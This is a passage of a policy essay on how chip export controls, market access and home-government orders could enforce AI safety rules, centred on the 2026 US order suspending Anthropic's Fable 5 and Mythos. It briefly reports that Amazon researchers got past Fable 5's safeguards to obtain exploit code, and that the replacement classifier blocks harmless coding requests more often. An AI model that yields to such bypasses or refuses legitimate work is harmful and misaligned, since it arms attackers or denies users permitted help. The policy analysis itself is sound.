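| New chips arrive, with no Chinese-owned tenant | The company shipping them | Before shipment |
| New chips arrive, and the shipper knows a Chinese-owned tenant will use more than the threshold | The company shipping them, under both requirements | Before shipment |
| The Chinese-owned tenant rents more than the threshold after the chips are installed | The owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer | Before providing that much compute |
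| The tenant was already renting more than the threshold before 19 November 2026 | The data centre | By 17 February 2027, to continue the service |
| The tenant rents less than the threshold | Nobody, under the remote-access requirement | Not applicable |

The tenant therefore doesn't apply for the licence, although it loses the compute if the data centre doesn't get one. If the tenant bought its own chips and placed them in the data centre, the seller would still need a licence. Quartz (2026) reports that BIS has required one since 2023 for sales to companies with Chinese parents, wherever those companies are.

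An operator can't easily stay below the threshold by spreading the tenant's work over several buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that share resources and balance workloads as one system, according to Morrison Foerster. It also can't rely on the minimum-content rule if it knows about a prohibited use. The remote-access requirement does exempt commercial recommendation systems, so the same tenant could rent 1,000 H200s to choose videos for users but would need a licensed data centre to train a chatbot on them.

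Shipping chips to a data centre in Malaysia doesn't by itself require a licence if the data centre's ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the shipper files the required reports. The separate requirement for serving a Chinese-owned tenant above the threshold still applies.

BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban. Its treatment of older arrangements is less clear, and Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data centres "significant but contestable".

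The rule gives the American government more information as well as more power to refuse. Exporters, foundries and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. American companies using the exemption must also file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Suppliers can add their own restrictions. Shortly before the rule appeared, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

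The government also acted quickly. The rule took effect three days after BIS released it on 16 November. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used the 2018 Act to avoid the usual notice and comment period. By contrast, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began more than five years after it proposed the AI Act.

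To enforce its chip rules, the United States could further restrict chip sales to countries that tolerate evasion, or limit what those countries export to the American market. Export limits might matter more to Malaysia than the chips, because it sells a lot of electronics to American buyers.

### Turning a licence into a safety rule

A chip licence could carry a safety condition, because BIS already attaches other conditions to licences. In January 2026 it allowed case-by-case sales to China of chips up to roughly the H200's level. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), an independent laboratory must check each shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

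The screening condition covers what the buyer does after the chips arrive, so BIS could in principle use the same method to require safety tests. A buyer that expected to need more chips would have a reason to keep its promise, but the chips it already had would keep working after BIS stopped future shipments. A supplier has more control when it rents out chips, because a cloud company can end a customer's access immediately. The remote-access rule extends export law to rented compute, so it could make future safety conditions easier to enforce.

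However, this argument has a large gap, because export controls cover only chips sent abroad and most new compute goes to the United States. If Nvidia supplies chips for an American developer's data centre in Texas, BIS has no export to license at that point. Export law would therefore give the US government much less leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are the most advanced, than over Mistral or a Malaysian cloud company.

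### When a developer gives in

A developer's response to the threat of denial depends on four quantities:

- *C* is the total cost of complying.
- *L* is the yearly loss from losing the chips.
- *T* is the number of years needed to find a substitute.
- *s* is the share of supply that the denial really blocks.

The developer complies if the cost of compliance, *C*, is less than *L* × *T* × *s*, where *L* is the annual cost of losing all its restricted chips, *T* is the number of years it would need to find a substitute, and *s* is the share of its supply that the denial would block. In an invented example, *L* is €10 billion, *T* is three years and *s* is 70%, so the expected loss is €21 billion. If compliance costs €15 billion, the developer complies.

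| Change to the example | Expected loss, € billion | Does the developer comply at a cost of 15? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 21 | Yes |
| It finds a substitute in 1.5 years | 10.5 | No |
| The denial blocks only 40% of supply | 12 | No |
| It sees a 70% chance that the government will carry out the threat | 14.7 | No |

With the other figures unchanged, the threat stops working if the developer can find a substitute in less than about 2.1 years or get at least half of its supply elsewhere. Smaller weaknesses can combine to produce the same result. If the substitute takes 2.4 years and the denial blocks 60% of supply, the loss is €14.4 billion, and the developer refuses.

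The main difference between chip leverage and market-access leverage is that chip leverage ends when a good substitute for American chips arrives. Losing access to those chips may hurt a developer much more at first than losing access to the EU, but a developer excluded from the EU loses its European revenue every year, because it can't replace that market. A safety rule that depends on chip supply could lose its force once a substitute arrives, even if the risk it addresses has grown.

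The model treats the yearly loss as constant, but a developer without new chips may fall further behind each year, and substitutes usually improve gradually. The share of chips blocked is also hard to measure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China despite the controls. Calculating the share blocked would also require knowing how many chips China would have bought without the controls.

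### Lost sales and new rivals

Denying chips costs the supplier money. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Chip designers use revenue to develop their next products, so lost sales could weaken the technical lead that gives the government its leverage. Customers who are denied chips may also fund a rival's efforts to improve its own. In an article described by Gear Live, Charles Mok argued that broad limits on remote access could push legitimate customers in other countries towards Chinese technology.

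Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers can get more out of the chips they have. It cites DeepSeek, which released a competitive model priced much lower than its American rivals after improving its use of memory and synthetic data. It also calls recent American policy inconsistent, which gives even friendly governments a reason to diversify their supply.

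Supporters of controls dispute the DeepSeek example. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* points out that DeepSeek trained its models on American chips it could buy legally because the restrictions came late. It blames such failures on delayed rules and poor enforcement, and still considers the reason for the controls sound. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence of what it could have done without American chips, though it does show that efficient engineering can reduce the yearly loss from being denied them. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' compute and recommends adding other restrictions, including checks on cloud customers.

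Supporters also doubt that selling chips would discourage China from making its own. The Institute for Security and Technology found no sign that the decision to allow H200 sales had altered China's drive for self-sufficiency. If China will fund its own chip industry anyway, sales help its developers now without prolonging their dependence. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimates that the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, which would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China's own chip production in 2026.

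The evidence on self-sufficiency is weak because the Institute for Security and Technology published its assessment only about two months after President Trump announced the H200 decision, leaving Chinese buyers little time to change their plans. But Chinese leaders had been pursuing a domestic chip industry for years before the controls, so a few permitted sales are unlikely to make them stop.

That reply works less well for customers outside China. A Malaysian or Brazilian cloud company has no national chip programme to protect, so the reliability of American supply could decide which chips it buys. Its alternatives are poor for now because Huawei's output is still small compared with Nvidia's. So the American government can threaten such companies without much immediate risk of losing them to Huawei, but each threat gives them more reason to switch once Chinese suppliers have chips to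 spare.

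## The case that the AI developers' home government decides

The US government can control OpenAI and Anthropic without withholding chips. Both are American companies, so it can give them orders and prosecute them if they disobey. On this view, the government with direct legal authority over a developer decides which safety rules that developer follows, and customers and suppliers matter less.

A developer can give up its European customers or look for substitute chips, but it can't escape its home government without moving the company. A home government can also forbid a developer to serve foreigners, which leaves a foreign regulator with no product to inspect or withdraw. The US government imposed such a ban on Anthropic in June 2026, while the EU was still negotiating for access to the company's most capable model.

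### Europe asks for access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, could outperform humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a small group of organisations a preview so they could repair their software before a wider release. The group was mostly American and included Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). European banks and governments couldn't test their defences against the model.

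By mid-May the European Commission had been asking for access to Mythos for weeks and had met Anthropic four or five times. According to Schaefer, the US government opposed wider access on security grounds. OpenAI offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model. A Commission spokesperson, quoted by LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, said the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

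The talks then made some progress. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on secure access arrangements, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

The Commission's failure to get the model that spring is weak evidence against market-access leverage, because the Commission could only ask for the model and couldn't yet enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

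### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

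Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

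Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such tricks, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no technical evidence against it.

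America's allies had to take their complaints to Washington. The British government asked for an exemption, but an unnamed source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that officials expected any relaxation to apply globally. Britain received no special treatment, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The European Commission also held talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) described ENISA as one of the bodies that lost access, but the Commission told MLex, in *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026), that Anthropic's invitation had never led to access.

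### The terms on which access returned

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

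By then, Anthropic had made several concessions, which it describes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant new bypasses quickly, and to set aside computing power for government research.

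The June order therefore passes the three tests of a binding rule. Anthropic had to obey it, faced criminal penalties if it didn't, and was within reach of American prosecutors. But the order contained no safety requirement. It restricted people by nationality, and Americans lost the models only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the same bypass. The safety measures came from private negotiations over how to get the order lifted.

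Those measures still reached the rest of the world. A programmer in Lyon who uses Fable 5 now works with the classifier that Anthropic built to satisfy American officials, which tends to block harmless coding requests more often. No European authority took part in that decision. American requirements can therefore spread abroad the way Bradford says European ones do.

European access to Mythos remained slow after the order ended. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, a month after the AI Office gained its powers and three months after Anthropic's offer. It didn't get the newer version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Anthropic also left Britain's institute out of the pre-release tests of 5.1, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The new European powers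 may have helped ENISA get access, but the timing alone isn't enough to tell, since Anthropic made its offer before either the powers or the American order existed.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had often sent them to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

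Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will get an item.

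The second ground fits the order poorly because it concerns a short list of countries, while Lutnick's order covered foreigners from everywhere. The first raises a question of procedure, because the same section of the Act sets out an interagency and public notice process. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed that process and what evidence it had, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

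A more basic difficulty is that a user in Toronto who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on a server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS has usually treated technology as "released" only when someone hands over the technology itself, such as source code. Even giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program in machine-readable form doesn't count, although engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing supports the same reading. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

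Commerce could reply that access may give away part of the technology, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. He considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but a blanket ban on foreign access harder to justify than a control on the weights. The Trump administration had withdrawn an earlier rule that controlled the weights of advanced models.

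On 23 June, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had complied on the first evening. A company facing criminal penalties at home may obey a legally doubtful order while it negotiates, so such an order can work for a few weeks. A permanent order would be easier to defeat, because the developer would gain much more from going to court. BIS's November rule on overseas data centres avoided this problem by licensing the chips instead.

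### State laws and bills in Congress

Some American states have more general rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. These developers must report serious incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

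These laws impose real safety duties, which the June order did not, but their penalties are small. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Such fines would be negligible for Anthropic, which went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), although it might lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken its own safety framework. New York's law also depends partly on market access, because most leading developers have their headquarters in California and the law reaches them by covering models they deploy in New York.

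Congress could override both laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the override could cover three state laws on frontier developers. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support an override, and the announcement of Mythos's abilities helped persuade Trahan to join him, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

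The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. As introduced in July, it would have set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Senate draft in September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would again override state law, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

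Support for an override has since weakened. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, published in November, sets a federal minimum that states can exceed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found on 4 December that none of the three main bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones.

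| Measure | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports | Law, in force from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards | Introduced in July, revised in November |
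| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions | Discussion draft |

None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

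The White House has moved faster than Congress. In October it set up the Super Intelligence Force, which has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act's licensing system as essentially a formal version of what the administration already does.

### Orders without a published standard

One objection to the home-government case is that a letter to one company isn't a general rule. Commerce never published the standard that Fable 5 had failed, so OpenAI and Google couldn't tell how to avoid the same treatment. The four House members asked whether the department had tested other models the same way. An article in War on the Rocks warned that without a proper institution, unverified claims by private companies can determine what the government does, a reasonable worry given that the complaint came from Amazon.

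The order also followed a long quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order.

The threat of a loss encourages safety work only if the work makes the loss less likely. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance of a shutdown that would cost it $5 billion, an expected loss of $500 million. If $100 million of extra testing would halve that chance, it would cut the expected loss by $250 million, more than the testing costs. But if the chance depends on the company's relations with the White House, testing won't reduce it, and the developer would do better to spend the money on lobbying.

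Supporters can reply that one order changed how the whole industry behaves. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that later in June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also notes that private letters about chips have often come before public rules.

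OpenAI's response shows that the threat is credible beyond Anthropic. Developers would still need a published standard to know what safety work the government wants. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided a statute sets out a clear and fair process.

### Governments that won't regulate and companies that leave

A home government may choose not to use its authority, and for most of 2025 and early 2026 the Trump administration argued against regulating AI. Its executive order of 2 June asked developers to submit models voluntarily for up to 30 days of testing before release. Chatham House says that, after lobbying, the administration reportedly cut this period from 90 days. The administration disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but ten days later it imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic.

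If the US government chooses not to regulate, an American developer with European customers still has duties under the AI Act. Supporters could say that this choice is also a decision, which is true inside the United States, but it leaves the EU free to make rules unless the US government forbids its companies to comply. California and New York have also acted without federal help. A home government's power to prohibit is therefore much stronger evidence for this position than its power to do nothing.

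Developers could in principle escape a strict home government by moving, and individual researchers can leave fairly easily. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the June order as a chance to recruit the many foreigners who work for American AI companies, because the order had cut some of them off from their own employers' models.

Moving a whole company would be much harder, because most of its data centres are in the United States. The move could also need permission, because sending a model's weights to a new headquarters in Paris or Toronto would be an export in the ordinary sense. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit export law most clearly. The government could try to stop the transfer with another letter.

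### Models beyond American authority

The US government has no such authority over Moonshot or DeepSeek. If Anthropic's tests were right, Kimi K2.7 could find every vulnerability in Amazon's report, so a hacker could have used it instead while Fable 5 was switched off. China's government already regulates Chinese developers, so supporters can still argue that each developer's home government decides. But that leaves two governments with different rules, and neither can make a safety rule for all advanced models. A developer in one country may also resist costly rules that its rivals in the other don't face.

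Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder for any government to control. A home government can stop a developer from publishing the weights, but it can't switch off copies that people have already downloaded. The June order worked within hours because Fable 5 ran only on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled.

Using this power also gives foreign customers a reason to choose models that the US government can't switch off. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks Europeans exaggerate the danger, because the June order was a hasty reaction to an alleged security flaw and the United States has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies. He still expects Europeans to find Chinese open-weight models tempting, because they perform comparably and cost much less to run. In June the EU asked Washington to guarantee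 its future access to American chips and models, but its negotiator came home without even an informal promise.

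## The case that market access and chip supply must be tied to the same rules

The fourth position is that a safety rule will last only if governments deny both market access and chips to anyone who breaks it.

The argument is that when only one bloc has a safety rule, the other helps keep developers who break it in business. If the EU excludes a developer for skipping a safety test, the developer can still buy American chips and sell its models elsewhere. If the United States refuses chips to a foreign developer for skipping the test, that developer can still build models with older or Chinese chips and sell them to Europeans.

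### Certifying states instead of companies

The most detailed plan for joining the two kinds of leverage comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify states, not companies or models. It would work in five steps:

1. States agree on minimum safety standards for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety.
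2. Each state writes those standards into its own law and sets up a regulator.
3. The IAIO checks whether the state has passed the laws and can enforce them, and certifies it if so.
4. Certified states refuse to import products if AI from an uncertified state went into them at any point in the supply chain.
5. Certified states also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified ones.

Suppose a Brazilian company builds medical software on a model from an uncertified country. Even though Brazil is certified, the software couldn't enter the EU, so the company has a reason to choose another model. The uncertified country loses both that customer and its supply of Nvidia chips.

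In the version Trager and colleagues sketch, national regulators would license large models, the companies that train them and the data centres they use. Their sample threshold for models is 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips couldn't rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. The BIS rule of November 2026 covers data centres of a similar size, but its test is who owns the customer, whereas the test under the IAIO scheme would be whether the customer had met the safety standard.

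Civil aviation is the model for this arrangement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards and audits how well each country supervises its airlines, but its members impose the penalties. If a country falls short of ICAO standards, American regulators can bar its airlines from operating in the United States.

Trager and colleagues cite some encouraging results. The world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, despite a many-thousandfold rise in passengers. The Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, found 76% of countries in compliance with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Neither figure is strong evidence for the method, because aircraft also became far safer for engineering reasons, and nobody can measure money laundering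 well enough to know whether compliance reduced it. A 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which Trager and colleagues also cite, provides better evidence. It found that agreements with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

Governments often fail to enforce agreements because punishing a violator is costly and each would rather leave it to the others. The IAIO could address this by making enforcement a condition of certification. If France kept importing AI products from an uncertified state, France would lose its own certificate. A government that wanted to avoid enforcing the import bans would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

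This stricter version is harder to start because governments must commit to trade bans before they know whom the bans will affect. It is also vulnerable if a few large markets leave. Trager and colleagues accept that one key state's exit could lead others to follow, leaving only the weaker, voluntary version, if anything survived.

### What Chips for Peace adds

Cullen O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, proposed a similar plan a year later in *Chips for Peace* (2024). Member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and preventing non-members from obtaining high-risk systems. A state that broke the safety standards could be expelled, which would cut it off from advanced chips and AI software. The name refers to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and O'Keefe compares the role of chips in his plan to that of enriched uranium in nuclear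 agreements.

The plan relies more on supply than the IAIO does, because its penalty is the loss of hardware and software, and it has no general ban on imports. Its main addition is the second commitment, under which the countries that gain most from AI would pay for programmes that help the others, through subsidised access to models, computing capacity for running them, or cash. A government that expects to lose little from staying outside may still join to receive these benefits.

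O'Keefe also warns that giving a state benefits can backfire if it leaves and keeps them. Subsidised access to a model on the provider's own servers is therefore safer to offer than chips or model weights.

### Adding the two threats together

Suppose complying with a standard would cost a state €15 billion, while losing its foreign markets for AI products would cost it €9 billion. Losing imported chips would cost it €10.5 billion, the earlier denial calculation's figure for a target that finds a substitute in 18 months. The table shows what the state would do given these invented numbers.

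| Situation | Market loss, € billion | Chip loss, € billion | Total | Does the state comply at a cost of 15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market threat alone | 9 | 0 | 9 | No |
| Chip threat alone | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 | No |
| Both threats | 9 | 10.5 | 19.5 | Yes |
| Both, but one member keeps buying and restores a third of the lost sales | 6 | 10.5 | 16.5 | Yes |
| Both, but one member keeps buying and restores 60% of the lost sales | 3.6 | 10.5 | 14.1 | No |
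| Both, but one member resells chips and halves the chip loss | 9 | 5.25 | 14.25 | No |

The coalition has a margin of €4.5 billion, so it can withstand the defection of a minor customer, but not of a major one or a member that quietly resells enough chips. Even if every member takes part, the state still refuses if it sees less than about a 77% chance that they will carry out both threats.

Making enforcement a condition of certification should discourage a small member from defecting, because it would then face the same bans. The condition would do little to discourage the United States. If the United States left, the remaining members couldn't withhold chips that American companies design, and they would lose most of their leverage over chip supply and much of their leverage over market access.

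Adding the two losses may also overstate the threat. A state without chips has fewer AI products to export, so it loses less when foreign markets close to it. If the overlap between the two losses exceeds €4.5 billion, the combined threat fails even if nobody defects.

The claim that a joint rule would last also has a problem. As the state finds substitutes for the chips, its chip loss shrinks, and once that falls below €6 billion, the combined loss from chips and market access no longer reaches €15 billion. But compliance may also get cheaper, because a state sets up its regulator and testing laboratories only once. If the remaining cost has dropped below €9 billion by the time good substitutes arrive, the threat of losing market access is enough to keep the state complying, and the chip threat would have been needed only to get it to comply in the first place.

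### Pax Silica

The United States already leads Pax Silica, an alliance on AI supply chains. Washington announced it in December 2025, and the early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Qatar, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. The EU and the Netherlands stayed out at first. MLex's *EU splits on US-led initiative* describes European governments as torn between wanting access to AI chips and worrying about the risk to their strategic autonomy.

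The EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica in June 2026. Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed the initiative, expected it to have 24 members by the end of that week, according to Tao's (2026) *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* in China's state-run Global Times, which cited the Financial Times. France was among the harshest critics and called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Commission replied that the declaration wasn't legally binding.

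That answer is correct, and it explains why Pax Silica falls well short of what O'Keefe had in mind. CEPA's *Pax Silica Can It Stop China* finds the membership criteria unclear and the commitments vague. A state can't lose its place for failing to test AI models when testing isn't a condition of membership.

In November 2026 the US government tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the wording on superintelligence and the risk to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). On 15 November the United States signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. No EU country signed, including the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Taiwan, where TSMC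 is based, did not sign either.

The declaration sets up five working groups, on subjects such as supply-chain security and AI adoption, and defines the "sensitive technologies" that members should protect from illicit transfer. But Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no trade bans or treaty obligations. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also questions how members will finance and monitor their commitments, including a proposed $250 million fund.

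European worries about autonomy go beyond this one text. When the EU and the United States were planning a dialogue on frontier models and chips in the summer, an EU official said that the bloc's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). That position is sensible for a regulator that expects pressure to weaken its law, but it makes a common standard harder to reach, because the United States is unlikely to tie its chip supply to rules that Brussels wrote alone.

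### Proposals for an international AI body

Other governments have been working on safety without the United States. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) with leaders and ministers from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and they ask governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

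By 25 September, 26 countries had signed the statement, but the United States and China still had not, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The Netherlands was the only original signatory from the hardware supply bloc. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this statement and the San Francisco Declaration, so some governments evidently see no conflict between the two.

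Canada, another signatory, wants a Technology Stability Board. Prime Minister Mark Carney raised the idea with other leaders, and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed a safety organisation with his G7 counterparts, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Three civil-society groups have asked EU leaders to back the board. It does not exist yet. On 3 December, Solomon told reporters that somebody needed to set it up very quickly, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026).

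The EU has renewed its push for a global agreement, which the Commission is pursuing through the G7, the G20 and the UN. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU hopes an agreement is more likely now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress.

| Initiative | Main backers | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
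| Pax Silica | United States, with the EU since June | AI supply chains | Political declaration |
| San Francisco Declaration | United States and nine partners | Economic security and sensitive technology | Political declaration with five working groups |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Finland and Norway | Safety tests, common standards and a possible UN institution | Joint statement |
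| Technology Stability Board | Canada | AI safety | Proposed |
| Global AI agreement | European Commission | International AI rules | Proposed |

None of these initiatives is binding, because no state or company would suffer an enforceable loss by ignoring them. Each also lacks part of what a joint rule would need. The American-led declarations include most of the chip suppliers but no safety standard, while the Finnish and Norwegian statement contains a call for safety standards but includes few of the chip suppliers.

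### Can anyone check compliance?

The import ban is the hardest part of the IAIO plan to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a pump with a Chinese open-weight model, and a company that downloads such a model leaves no shipping record. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that the law would have to develop further. The ban would be more practical if it covered only AI services and products that openly include a model, though it would penalize an uncertified state less.

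Checking the developers is also difficult because an inspector who knows enough to judge a leading model may learn secrets that a rival government would like to have. The IAIO would therefore leave inspections to each country's own regulator and assess only the regulator. This protects secrets, but it means trusting the US government to be strict with OpenAI and the Chinese government to be strict with DeepSeek. O'Keefe worries that governments may go easy on their national champions. The IAIO would also cover only civilian AI, so a state could escape the rules by putting a dangerous project under military control.

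Chips might eventually help solve this by recording how developers use them without revealing the details. O'Keefe calls the proposals nascent, says nobody knows how well they would withstand a determined government, and notes that nuclear inspections took decades to develop. For now, a joint rule would have to rest on things outsiders can check fairly well, such as who runs large data centres and whether a regulator really has staff and powers.

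### Poorer states and the cost of joining

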